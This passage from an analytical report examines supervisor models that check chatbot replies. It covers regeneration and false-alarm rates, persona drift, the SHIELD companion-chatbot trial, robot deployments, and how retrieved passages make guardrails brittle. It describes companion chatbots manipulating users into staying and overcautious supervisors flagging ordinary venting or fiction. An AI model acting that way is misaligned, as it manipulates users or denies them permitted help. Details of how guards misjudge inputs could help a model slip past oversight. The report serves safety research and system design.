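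The definition of *A*(*s*) is also a problem because it requires a reply to be safe however the user reacts. An upset person can become more upset after almost any reply, so if the safe set excludes severe distress, there may be no admissible reply to an upset user. A designer could instead accept replies that are very likely to keep the conversation safe, but small risks add up over a long conversation, and the guarantee becomes statistical. Ramnauth and colleagues make the same complaint about training.

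A guarantee requires enforcement, but enforcement is far from enough to provide one. For a real chatbot, the useful measure of enforcement is how many bad replies it prevents.

### What regeneration can achieve

Some invented rates give a sense of scale. The supervised model writes a bad draft 10% of the time, and the supervisor has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 first drafts, 100 are bad. The supervisor catches 60 of them and passes 40. It also flags 45 of the 900 good drafts and passes the other 855. That leaves 895 replies that go out immediately, and the share of them that are bad is

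40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5%.

The app then asks for 105 new drafts. If each one is an independent draw with the same 10% chance of being bad, 4.5% of the drafts the supervisor passes will again be bad, and the same is true of every later attempt. Retrying eventually gets everyone a reply, but it doesn't make the released replies any safer, and about 45 of the 1,000 users still get a bad one.

Feedback should make the new drafts better than the old ones, but at these rates it can't help much, because 40 of the 45 bad replies were first drafts that the supervisor passed. Even if every redraft were perfect, 4% of replies would still be bad. Raising the supervisor's recall from 60% to 80% would cut the share of bad replies to 2.3%, even without feedback.

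Assuming that the drafts are independent is also optimistic. A model that writes one clingy draft is likely to write another, since both follow from the same conversation. Anthropic observed something similar in its tests with old conversations, where a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them.

In the extreme case, the 10% of bad drafts all come from 100 conversations in which the model is stuck and every draft is bad. If the supervisor has a fresh 60% chance of catching each draft, then every one of those conversations ends in a bad reply, because sooner or later the supervisor misses one. Regeneration has then achieved nothing except delay. A limit on attempts helps, provided that the app sends a fixed reply when it reaches the limit:

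| Per 1,000 replies | Bad replies sent | Fixed replies sent |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 100 | 0 |
| Fixed reply after the first flag | 40 | 105 |
| Independent drafts, redraft until one passes | 45 | 0 |
| Stuck model, redraft until one passes | 100 | 0 |
| Stuck model, three drafts and then a fixed reply | 78 | 22 |

The supervisor might instead make the same mistake on every similar draft. Then 40 of the 100 stuck conversations would get a bad reply on the first attempt, and the supervisor would reject every draft in the other 60. Extra attempts would neither help nor do harm.

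These rates apply to single replies, and most conversations have many. If 4.5% of released replies are bad and errors are independent between turns, a conversation with 20 replies has a 60% chance of containing at least one bad reply. Without the supervisor, the chance would be 88%. Whether that improvement is worthwhile depends on the harm, because a clingy goodbye is a nuisance but a reply that encourages self-harm could be fatal.

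### Delay

Regeneration also adds delay. If a draft takes three seconds and a check takes one, a reply that passes first time arrives after four seconds. With the rates above, the average wait is about 4.5 seconds, but roughly one reply in ten takes eight seconds or more. The app also can't show a reply while the model is still writing it.

The effect of a delayed reply depends on the setting. When Ramnauth and colleagues put their observer in a robot that made small talk, people sometimes took the extra pauses for thoughtfulness. In their work with children who had been taken out of class to calm down, they concluded that even a well-chosen reply could seem dismissive if it came late.

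Speed also influenced OpenAI's router. It first sent sensitive messages to slower reasoning models. According to OpenAI (2025), by October 2025 it sent sensitive messages from chats with non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant so that users would get help "more quickly".

Saying nothing takes no time and is sometimes the right choice. In the school project, the robot could stop prompting a child who repeatedly refused to respond, because more questions might have made things worse. Another of the team's robots, which helped autistic adults practise small talk at home, skipped a planned session if its camera and microphone suggested that people were already talking. Both robots were in the room with the user, where a pause is normal. But a person in distress who writes to a chatbot and gets no reply cannot tell whether the silence was deliberate.

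### Over-correction

In the example above, 45 of the 105 drafts that the supervisor rejected were good. Users won't notice most of these mistakes if the system regenerates the draft, because the new reply is usually good too, although about two of the 45 drafts are replaced with a bad one. If the system sends a fixed reply instead, users can see all 45 mistakes.

OpenAI's router drew complaints of this kind. The Decoder reported that users in a Reddit Q&A with OpenAI staff about GPT-5.1 said the router had taken over when they vented about work, expressed emotions without suicidal intent, or acted out fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons. Some wanted a way to turn it off. The Decoder notes that these users were more engaged and technically minded than most, so their complaints can't establish how often the router overreacted.

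Some of the flags may have been correct under the classifier's rule. Turley had said that the router would respond to emotional topics, and venting about work is one. If so, a more accurate classifier would have annoyed the same people, and the remedy would be a narrower rule or a milder intervention.

Mild interventions are easier to justify when false alarms are common, and OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms will be common because the emergencies it looks for are so rare. Anthropic shows its banner quite freely, including to people who ask how to help someone else and to people writing fiction about suicide, because an unnecessary banner does them little harm. An unnecessary message to a relative could do real damage, so OpenAI has good reason to have a person check each message before it is sent. OpenAI also tested its safety summaries in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful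 preference between replies written with and without them.

Even a mild correction from a supervisor can do harm if it changes what the model tells the user. Ramnauth and colleagues propose an observer for a tutoring chatbot that keeps a running score of how negative the tutor has been and becomes stricter as the score approaches a limit. Early on, the observer would let the tutor say, "That answer is incorrect; try again." After several blunt corrections, it would allow only gentler replies, such as "You're close. Let's work through it step by step." That reply is kinder, but it could be false, since a student who has just made a fourth mistake in a row may not be close to the answer.

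## Trials of supervised conversations

Several trials have tested supervisors on working chatbots. They provide fairly good evidence that a supervisor can change what a chatbot writes. It is much less clear whether users benefit, because most of the trials measured the chatbot's replies, not their effect on users.

### Small talk

In *More than Chit-Chat*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) tested an early version of their observer on small talk. Bad small talk does little harm, but its faults build up over a conversation and people notice them quickly.

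The team first measured how well the models conversed without supervision. Three volunteers had 150 text conversations with GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2, all now several generations old. Each model was given a one-sentence instruction to be a friendly companion who makes casual small talk. Two research assistants then rated 1,547 messages from 1 to 5 on four criteria, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

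| | People's average | Models' average | Models' change per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordiness | 1.23 | 4.55 | +0.10 |
| Specificity | 1.66 | 4.54 | +0.11 |
| Coherence | 4.56 | 1.88 | −0.10 |
| Positive tone | 2.99 | 3.02 | No clear change |

When a volunteer said they were learning the piano, one model replied with four questions: what had made them start, whether a particular moment had inspired them, whether they had run into any challenges and whether they had a favourite piece. The volunteer found the conversation hard to follow.

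The last column shows the drift that the observer was meant to stop, but this drift explains only a small part of the gap in wordiness between models and people. A conversation had about ten messages, so a rise of 0.10 per message adds at most one point by the end. The gap was 3.3 points, so most of it must have been there from the first reply. A better opening instruction might have closed some of it without a supervisor.

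The observer, a second copy of GPT-3.5, doesn't read the whole draft. It works from measurements of these features:

- brevity, which is the number of tokens compared with a limit;
- tone, from a program called VADER that scores text using a list of emotional words and some simple rules;
- specificity, which is the number of names and descriptive words compared with the most that people used;
- coherence, from a calculation of how much the mix of meanings in the draft differs from that in the previous reply.

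It also checks how close the draft is in meaning to words such as "help" and "assist", because the models kept offering assistance that nobody had asked for.

The tone score combines VADER's score for the whole draft, *H*, with its scores for the *n* separate sentences, *s*ᵢ:

*C* = *w*_H × *H* + (1/*n*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ.

The weights *w* come from the first 150 conversations. If every weight were 0.5, a draft with an overall score of −0.8 and two sentences at −0.9 and −0.5 would get −0.4 − 0.35 = −0.75, which is just low enough for the observer to treat it as invalid. A sympathetic reply could also get a low score on a word-based measure like this because it contains "sorry" and "awful". Tone was also the only criterion on which the models already matched people and didn't drift.

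To test the observer, the same three volunteers had 50 more conversations, this time with a supervised GPT-3.5. The observer let 106 of the model's 250 replies (42.4%) through with a hint for the next turn, such as "Your response was overly negative; aim for a neutral or lighthearted tone." It gave forced feedback on another 14 (5.6%), which made the model rewrite the draft. In total, it intervened on nearly half of the replies. Serious faults may have been more common than rewrites, because the system used a random factor to limit rewrites and keep the conversation moving.

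The supervised replies were closer to the volunteers' own messages on all four criteria than the replies of unsupervised GPT-3.5. This is good evidence that the observer changed the model's behaviour, but the test favoured the observer in two ways. The team had set its weights, limits and keywords using conversations by the same three people who then tested it, so it was in effect tuned to their style of small talk. The raters also scored the replies on the same four qualities the observer was built to enforce.

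In the next test, twenty-five new volunteers, mostly young adults from the local community, each had three spoken conversations with a small robot called Jibo running the supervised model and three with it running the unsupervised one, in random order. Twenty-one complained about the unsupervised replies, with comments such as "rambling" and "like speaking to a wall". Twenty-three praised the supervised ones as relevant, natural or human-like. The observer therefore worked for people whose conversations had not been used to tune it, although the task was the same.

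Finally, 100 people recruited online watched videos of five of those volunteers talking with each version of the robot. On ten-point scales, they rated the supervised robot higher by 1.5 points for naturalness, 1.0 for responsiveness and 1.8 for how much it sounded like casual chat. They all judged the same five pairs of conversations, which is a small sample despite the number of raters. The team had also edited the videos to even out the pauses, which hid some of the delay caused by supervision.

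None of these tests compared the observer with a simpler method, such as a longer instruction listing the four norms or a reminder every few turns. The unsupervised model had only its one-sentence instruction, so either method might have achieved much of the same improvement.

### When to correct and what to say

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) did compare supervision with plain reminders, on newer models and a different task. Researchers sometimes have a language model play a student so that they can test teaching software without recruiting real students, but the model gradually drops the role. In this study, the model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day.

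GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a severe and a moderate version of the student, while another copy of DeepSeek played the friend. Each conversation had 28 messages. After every four messages, all four models rated the latest stretch for 18 ADHD symptoms, scoring each from 0 to 3. The average of their totals, out of 54, measured how strongly the student still came across as having ADHD.

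With no correction, the score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so drift isn't just a quirk of older models. Leins and colleagues tried three ways of correcting it:

- a two-sentence reminder to stay in character;
- the full description of the character, repeated word for word;
- a specific instruction from a separate monitor model, which saw the recent messages and which symptoms had become too weak or too strong.

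They sent the reminder and the description either after messages 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. They tested the specific instruction only with the score-based timing. They ran each combination of model, severity and correction 25 times, for a total of 1,200 conversations.

| Correction | Timing | Final score | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
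| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder | Triggered by drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | Triggered by drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | Triggered by drift | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover the period from the eighth message onwards, when corrections could begin. In that period, scores fell by 2.39 points per rating without correction and by 0.32 with specific instructions, which is about 87% slower. Over the whole conversation, specific instructions reduced the average loss by about 61%, from 19.9 points to 7.7. The uncorrected conversations lost roughly 8 of those 19.9 points before the eighth message, so an earlier first correction might have helped more.

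Sending corrections only after drift was no better overall than sending them on a schedule. This weakens the case for supervisors, because a schedule needs no monitoring. However, the trigger in this study typically fired at four of the five opportunities in each conversation for the full description, and at all five for the reminder. It therefore behaved much like a schedule, so the result doesn't rule out that a more selective trigger would work better.

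The corrections also wore off quickly. Each one stayed in the model's context for a single reply. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings when the model had just received the full description, and fell by 5.2 points when it had not. The second figure includes the steep early drop, which exaggerates the difference, but a single hint probably won't have a lasting effect.

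The content of the supervisor's messages seemed to matter more than their timing. The short reminder made no clear difference to the moderate version of the student, perhaps because a model asked to be only slightly distractible needs a description of that behaviour. The specific instruction slowed the decline in both versions. The small-talk observer's hints are also specific, since they identify the norm the model has broken.

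The 87% probably overstates the advantage of specific instructions. The monitor had scores for the same 18 symptoms that decided the final result. It also had the recent conversation, and the study can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the instruction's wording. The models that played the student also supplied the ratings, and no human checked whether the student was believable. The monitor's target was each model's own behaviour in the first four messages, so if a model started with a caricature of ADHD, a successful correction would have preserved it.

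Consistency is also the wrong goal for some chatbots. A companion app that pleads with a user to stay may be perfectly in character, so its supervisor has to recognise that the behaviour is bad even when it is consistent.

### Warnings for companion chatbots

SHIELD, the supervisor that Ben-Zion and colleagues built for companion chatbots, checks for such behaviour. Their 100 test prompts consisted of 18 for each of the five unhealthy dynamics and ten technical questions as controls. Language models wrote the prompts, some of which were designed to invite a bad reply. Five chatbots answered each prompt once, but two calls failed, leaving 498 exchanges.

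The headline result is that SHIELD reduced inappropriate content from 12.9% to 5.2% of exchanges. But the chatbots didn't write better replies under supervision. SHIELD leaves a flagged reply as it is and adds a warning, so the 5.2% is just the share of exchanges with a bad reply that it missed:

12.9% × (1 − 0.594) ≈ 5.2%,

where 0.594 is its recall. To call this a reduction in harm is to assume that a warning cancels out the reply above it. No users took part, so the trial can't show whether a lonely person who reads "Please don't leave" followed by a warning would leave, stay, or resent the interruption.

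The results differ a good deal between chatbots:

| Chatbot | Bad replies | Bad replies caught | Good replies | Good replies not passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 8 | 84 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14 | 11 | 86 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 7 | 86 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 11 | 6 | 88 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 6 | 90 | 3 |
| Total | 64 | 38 | 434 | 23 |

Of the 23 good replies in the last column, 22 were false alarms and one was a failed call. At least 13 of the 22 came from Gemma 3 1B, by far the smallest of the five models. Perhaps it writes clumsy replies that look worse than they are. Without Gemma's replies, SHIELD's false-positive rate would be about 2.5% instead of 5%, and its recall would be 54% instead of 59%. An operator therefore can't assume the overall figures apply to a different chatbot. There were also few bad replies, so even for all five chatbots together, the 95% confidence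 interval for recall runs from 47% to 71%.

The supervisor's performance also depends heavily on how the operator words its instructions. SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 bad replies when the instructions defined each of the five dynamics, 30 when they gave a few keywords for each, and 19 when they gave only the names. The shorter instructions also caused fewer false alarms. SHIELD caught only 29 bad replies when it ran on the better-known Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Llama 4 Scout. The headline figures are probably a little optimistic, because they come from the version that had the highest recall of those tested on the same exchanges.

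The biggest difficulty for SHIELD in ordinary use would be false alarms, because its precision of 63% would fall as bad replies became rarer. If only 1% were bad and its error rates stayed the same, Bayes' rule gives

precision = (0.594 × 0.01) / (0.594 × 0.01 + 0.051 × 0.99) ≈ 10.5%.

Roughly nine in ten warnings would then be mistakes. With the error rates for the four larger chatbots, precision would rise to about 18%, so most warnings would still be wrong. Users who see that many mistaken warnings may well stop reading them.

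The test was also easier than real use in some respects. Each conversation was one message and one reply, whereas emotional dependence can build up over weeks. The psychotherapist who labelled the exchanges was also a senior member of the team, so the same group defined the problem, wrote SHIELD's instructions and decided which answers were right. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that the group was mostly male and European, with backgrounds in psychiatry and neuroscience, and that people disagree about what an AI companion should be allowed to do. The trial does support the narrower conclusion that a general model given a page of definitions can spot manipulation that Llama Guard 4 missed completely.

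### In homes and a school

The small-talk observer was next used to help people practise. *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2025) describes a trial in which 25 adults with autism spectrum disorder had a Jibo robot at home for about a week. During a daily window that each participant chose, the robot held several short conversations and then gave feedback, such as a suggestion to talk about their own hobbies next time. The observer kept the robot's replies within the norms of small talk. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 wrote the feedback, using the observer's measurements of the users' replies.

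Across 225 sessions, the share of conversations that users started themselves rose from 34% in the first session to 64% in the last. Users made eye contact with the robot in 24% of turns at first and 51% at the end. All 25 users improved on both measures. The ten who had stronger autistic traits and lived with caregivers had the most room to improve. They started 14% of conversations at first and 55% by the end.

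These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the observer helped. Every participant had the supervised robot, so the improvement could have come from the daily practice, the feedback or growing used to the machine. The first figure could also have risen without any learning. The robot spoke first if the user didn't, and Ramnauth and colleagues had programmed it to wait longer before doing so as the training went on. Someone who always took twenty seconds to say hello might have been too slow on the first day and in time by the end of the week. But the robot also gradually dropped its spoken reminders to make eye contact and greet it, which should have made both tasks harder.

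The measurements also come entirely from conversations with the robot. In a separate online survey by the team, autistic adults said small talk would be useful for making friends, dating, and finding or keeping a job. The measurements don't establish whether greeting Jibo more often helps with any of these.

The recordings show some limits of the supervisor. The robot's replies became longer during the study, even though the supervisor checked for brevity. Users' replies became longer too, so the robot may just have been matching them, and the supervisor may still have kept every reply under its length limit. In one conversation, a user mentioned feeding his cat, Cheddar, and the robot started asking about cheeses. Similar misunderstandings occurred with eight other users. A question about cheese can be short, cheerful and unspecific, so a supervisor that measures those qualities is unlikely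 to stop it.

The team's most demanding deployment lasted a month at a public school in New York City, in a room where the school sends children who are too upset to stay in class (Ramnauth, *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Therapy*). The children were between kindergarten and fifth grade, and some had diagnoses such as autism or post-traumatic stress disorder. A robot could greet them, chat, lead breathing exercises, or draw and tell stories with them. The aim was to help them recover faster and miss less class.

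Ramnauth and colleagues used two levels of supervision. Each activity had its own observer with its own rules. During drawing, for example, the robot could encourage the child but not correct them. A higher-level observer chose between activities, and could interrupt the conversation to start breathing exercises if a child became fixated on one subject. Interrupting is normally bad manners, and a supervisor with the small-talk rules would have had no reason to do it.

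This deployment is only weak evidence about chatbots that write freely, because the team had prepared templates for the activities. The observers mostly controlled timing, using signs such as long silences and repeated refusals. The team had to write new rules for the school, as it had for the autism training. It reused the general design from one project to the next, but never tested a finished supervisor in a new setting.

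Ramnauth and colleagues (2026) focus on the design and leave the results to an earlier paper. They accept that their deployments don't show that the higher-level observer outperforms other methods, and present the deployments as proof that such a system can run with real users. A school could test whether the observer helps by using the same robot with the observer switched on in some weeks and off in others, and comparing how many minutes the children spend out of class.

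## What a supervisor can and cannot judge from a conversation

The robot that helped autistic adults practise small talk had a camera and a microphone, so it could often tell when other people were talking in the room. A chatbot's supervisor usually has only text. Even with sensors, noise, interruptions and blocked views made the robot's estimates unreliable in homes, and Ramnauth and colleagues concluded that an observer "can only enforce constraints over the features it can reliably estimate".

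What a supervisor can judge therefore depends on where the relevant fact is:

| Where the fact is | A hard example |
|---|---|
| In one message | A user asks for a fasting plan and mentions a stomach ulcer halfway through a long paragraph |
| Only in the whole transcript | A user asks whether to text his girlfriend, then whether he is overthinking it, then whether to apologise, until the chatbot is making all his decisions |
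| Outside the transcript | The user has an ulcer but mentioned it last month or not at all, is 14 years old, or is asking about divorce while her husband is in the room |
| In dispute among competent people | A reply comforts a suicidal user and suggests professional help, but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI |

A supervisor can still miss a fact in a single message, but a better model can fix that. People also find such facts easy to label. For *When Patients Cut In* (2026), two annotators checked whether a medical chatbot had asked a particular question about eye redness in each of 60 dialogues. They agreed on all 60, and a language model judge matched them on 59.

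### Patterns across a transcript

Emotional dependence is harder to judge because most of its signs are harmless by themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from the companion services Character.AI and Replika. Annotators marked each user message for 14 behaviours that can signal overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether a feeling is justified. They separately marked any harm that arose through the relationship, such as distress when the AI seemed not to care.

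At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Harm was visible in 10.5% of the conversations. A supervisor that flagged every conversation with at least one sign would flag 72 of them, of which at most 12 involved visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend watching for signs that recur and combine, for instance when a user keeps deferring to the AI and also has nobody else to talk to.

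They also argue that replies that are harmless individually can cause harm together. One comforting reply to someone who has fallen out with a friend is fine, but a hundred that never suggest talking to the friend may contribute to the user withdrawing. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure it. The annotators coded overreliance in users' messages, not in the replies, and the data can't establish what caused the harm.

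Three open language models were then tested on detecting the 14 behaviours. For 12 of them, at least one set-up reached an F1 score of 0.70 or more. The test was easier than live use, partly because the models saw up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a live supervisor can't do. The behaviour in question was also present in one in five test messages, whereas users deferred emotionally to the AI in only 87 of 12,726 messages. The best detector for that behaviour had an F1 score of 0.93. If its precision and recall were equal in the test, its precision at the natural rate would be about 27%. The real figure could be higher, because half of the negative test messages were deliberately difficult.

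Treating the AI as a genuine companion was the most widespread of the 12 behaviours and the hardest to detect, probably because it closely resembles ordinary affection. Role-play causes a similar problem. The researchers removed 41 transcripts by hand because they consisted entirely of storytelling, but a live supervisor would have to judge whether "I can't live without you" is a line in a story.

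None of the models detected the two rarest behaviours. One of these behaviours, returning compulsively to the AI, appeared only once and is hard to detect from a single transcript. Among users with usable timestamps, the median chat history covered about a tenth of a day.

### The argument from identical transcripts

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same message: "Can you plan a three-day fast for me?" One is healthy. The other has a stomach ulcer and hasn't mentioned it. The supervised model drafts the same plan for both, and the supervisor has to pass it or block it. In this situation, even a perfect reader of text will fail one of them:

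1. A supervisor's verdict depends only on its input.
2. Two situations can give it the same input and need different verdicts.
3. It treats both situations in the same way.
4. So it makes a mistake in at least one of them.

Deciding at random doesn't help. If the supervisor blocks this plan with probability *p*, it fails the healthy person with probability *p* and the person with the ulcer with probability 1 − *p*, so the two failure probabilities always add up to 1.

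Now suppose that 20% of the people who send this message are in danger. The supervisor's error rate is

0.2 × (1 − *p*) + 0.8 × *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

This is lowest when *p* is zero, so the supervisor makes the fewest mistakes by passing every plan, and it is then wrong 20% of the time. No amount of training can reduce that figure while the input stays the same. For a whole stream of conversations, the minimum error rate is

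Σ P(*x*) × min(*d*(*x*), 1 − *d*(*x*)),

where P(*x*) is the share of conversations that give the supervisor input *x*, and *d*(*x*) is the share of those in which the user is in danger.

A supervisor that passes every plan misses everyone in danger. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does *c* units, passing every plan does an average of 0.2*c* units of harm per message and blocking every plan does 0.8. The supervisor should therefore block every plan if *c* is more than 4, even though it would be wrong 80% of the time. Changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other, because the person in danger and the person who is safe get the same score.

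The minimum of 20% measures what happens to users, not whether the supervisor was reasonable. A supervisor that did the best it could with its information may not be to blame, just as we don't usually blame a doctor for not knowing about a condition that the patient concealed. But its decision still counts as a mistake, because the person with the ulcer gets the fasting plan.

### Giving the supervisor more input

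Giving the supervisor more information can reduce its errors, but it still can't distinguish between people whose conversations give the same evidence. Suppose it can read the earlier conversations of 1,000 people who ask for the fasting plan, 200 of whom are in danger. Of those 200, 120 have mentioned their condition before. Another 40 people seem to have a condition but don't, perhaps because they once asked on behalf of a relative. If the supervisor blocks the plan for all 160, it makes 80 misses and 40 false alarms, so its error rate falls from 20% to 12%. The 80 people it misses are among the 840 with no warning sign, and it can't tell them apart from the rest.

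Real conversations suggest that earlier sessions contain a lot of relevant information. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 15,555 health conversations from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model rated the safety of the replies from 1 to 7, first using only the current conversation and then with a profile drawn from the user's earlier ones. The researchers counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or lower.

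Without the profile, between 21% and 26% of conversations were rated high-risk, depending on the country. Adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had looked safe were unsafe for the person asking. Fitness advice changed the most, from one of the safest-looking subjects to one of the riskiest.

No clinician checked these ratings, and a judge that has just read about someone's illnesses might become more cautious about everything. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against such general caution. In that study, a language model rated the same health and financial advice with and without an invented user profile. The profile lowered the typical score from 5 out of 7 to 3 for highly vulnerable users, but for users with low vulnerability the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

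Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. They added up to five personal facts to each question, choosing either the facts that users said they were most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant. Neither set fully closed the gap.

More input can also make a supervisor worse. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's message before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects five supervisors: three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models prompted to act as guards. The supervisors judged 6,795 harmful requests with and without five harmless passages from Wikipedia. The passages didn't change what the user was asking for, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

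On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts. When the supervisors judged replies instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand and found 64% were for the worse. A single passage was enough to cause most of the instability, and even randomly chosen passages caused some.

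The supervisors may have learned to associate encyclopaedic text with safety. On harmless requests that sounded dangerous, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were mistakes. Telling the supervisors to ignore the documents made verdicts on requests more stable for three of the five, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

This is the reverse of the fasting example, because the supervisor's input changes while the right verdict stays the same. A user profile might distract a supervisor in the same way, although She and colleagues tested only documents. An operator who adds a profile should check that verdicts change only when something relevant changes.

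### The cost to privacy

Reading more of a user's life is also intrusive. Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring for overreliance "could itself become a form of surveillance", especially if a company keeps the results as a profile or uses them to increase engagement. The second risk is serious for companion apps, because a company could use a record showing that a user finds it hard to leave either to protect him or to keep him there. The conversations also contain details about partners and relatives who never agreed to be monitored.

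Whether reading users' histories is worth the intrusion depends on what it can prevent. In the fasting example, reading 1,000 people's histories avoids 120 misses but causes 40 false alarms, which may be justified if the misses could put people in hospital. It would be hard to justify for clingy goodbyes, since a supervisor can usually recognise those from the user's message and the draft.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that for most of the harms they found, the information needed to avoid them was already in the user's history. A service that stores those conversations wouldn't need to collect anything new, although users may not expect this use of them. Short notes limited to serious dangers, like OpenAI's safety summaries, seem a better compromise than a full profile. Turning on a microphone to find out who is in the room would be hard to justify for a text chatbot.

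### Asking, or leaving the decision to someone else

The supervisor could instead have the supervised model ask whether the user has any medical conditions. If 140 of the 200 people in danger answered truthfully and none of the healthy people said yes, only 60 mistakes would remain, or 6%. Asking also lets the user decide what to reveal.

Asking the user fails when people don't know the answer or won't give it, and the question can do harm. One man in the overreliance study told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and was furious when it responded by asking his name. When a user is trying to say goodbye, almost any question keeps him in the conversation longer.

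Abstaining from a judgement on the fasting plan is of limited help to the supervisor, because the app must still show the plan or hold it back, which amounts to passing or blocking it. A human reviewer who reads the same transcript faces the same problem unless they can learn more, for example by contacting the user.

Even then, people's judgement is limited. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. If a supervisor abstains on the cases that nobody can judge, its test accuracy on the rest will rise, but the users it left out will not benefit.

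### Actions that suit both cases

The best objection to this argument is that the two people may not need different treatment. They do if the supervisor can only pass or block the fasting plan. But it could have the model add that people with ulcers and certain other conditions shouldn't fast without medical advice. If that reply is acceptable for both people, the supervisor doesn't need to know which of them is asking. The argument works only when no available action is acceptable in both situations.

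This is why the supervisor in the report's opening example doesn't need to know about the man's week or his family. A friendly goodbye suits almost anyone who says they are leaving. Other decisions have no such middle option. For example, a company either tells a user's relative that the user may be suicidal or doesn't.

Warnings don't always close the gap either. Kempermann and colleagues' judge considered a reply's safeguards and still gave lower scores to advice for highly vulnerable users.

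*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor called JudiAct, trained to choose between four actions. It can allow a reply, add a warning, ask for clarification or verification (called "review"), or refuse. It reads images as well as text. For example, if a user asks for the lift and their photo shows a fire, the right action is to warn them and direct them to a safe exit. If they want to use a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, someone first needs to find out what kind it is.

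The JudiBench benchmark includes groups of four cases that combine two images with two requests. In one group, the images are two crops of a photo of a lifting sling, and only one of them shows that the sling is frayed. Using the frayed sling in a lesson with no load is fine, but lifting with it calls for a warning. Lifting also calls for a warning when the crop doesn't show the damage, because the user should check the whole sling first. The supervisor can give that warning without knowing whether the sling is damaged, because it is useful either way.

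JudiAct chose the right action for all four cases in 49 of 120 groups. The model it was built from did so in 27, and a larger version in 34. He and colleagues also changed the rules while keeping everything else the same. They scored the models on diagnosing the problem and on choosing the right action both before and after the change, giving the two parts equal weight. JudiAct scored 70% and the larger model 18%. When they changed only the order or numbering of the rules, which should not affect the right action, JudiAct was right on both versions about 89% of the time.

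Most of the other supervisors did worst on the two intermediate actions, although Llama Guard 4 did worst on refusals. The figures below are F1 scores for judging requests:

| Supervisor | Allow | Warn | Review | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | 73.9 | 5.9 | 22.3 | 73.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 76.4 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 11.2 |
| JudiAct | 82.9 | 76.2 | 61.3 | 80.8 |

The comparison gives JudiAct an advantage because it learned from 20,126 examples that the same team had labelled in the same way. Llama Guard 4 was built to choose between safe and unsafe, not between four actions. The results are therefore good evidence that a small model can learn when to warn or ask, but weaker evidence that it would do so under another operator's rules. JudiAct also got at least one case wrong in most groups of four.

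The choice of action affected how useful the final answers were. On four benchmarks that reward appropriate help as well as caution, answers scored 67% on average without a supervisor. GuardReasoner-Omni, a stricter supervisor, suppressed risk best when it ran before the answer, but it lowered the average score to 48%. JudiAct raised the average to 70%, compared with 67% without a supervisor.

### When competent people disagree

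Some cases stay difficult even when everyone has all the facts. *SimBench* (2025) describes DICES, a dataset in which 173 people rated the safety of chatbot replies. In one conversation, the chatbot ends with "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." This could be considerate or a guilt trip. Jafari and colleagues note that the raters in this dataset disagreed substantially and that their demographics partly predicted the disagreement.

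Annotators tend to agree less as the judgement becomes less factual. Two annotators agreed on all 60 medical dialogues when judging whether the chatbot had asked its question, but on 55 of 60 when judging whether a chatbot had provided the information it should. They disagreed mainly about how strictly to apply the criteria for escalating a case.

Agreement is also harder to reach on longer conversations. *SafeTutors* (2026) measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was about 0.05 lower for tutoring conversations with several turns than for single exchanges, perhaps because it was unclear when a problem had begun.

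For JudiBench and its training data, pairs of annotators chose the same one of the four actions in 85.5% of 27,819 cases. Only 2% of their disagreements were between allowing and refusing, while 36% were between allowing and warning. A supervisor that confuses "allow" with "warn" may therefore be making a choice some annotators would have made.

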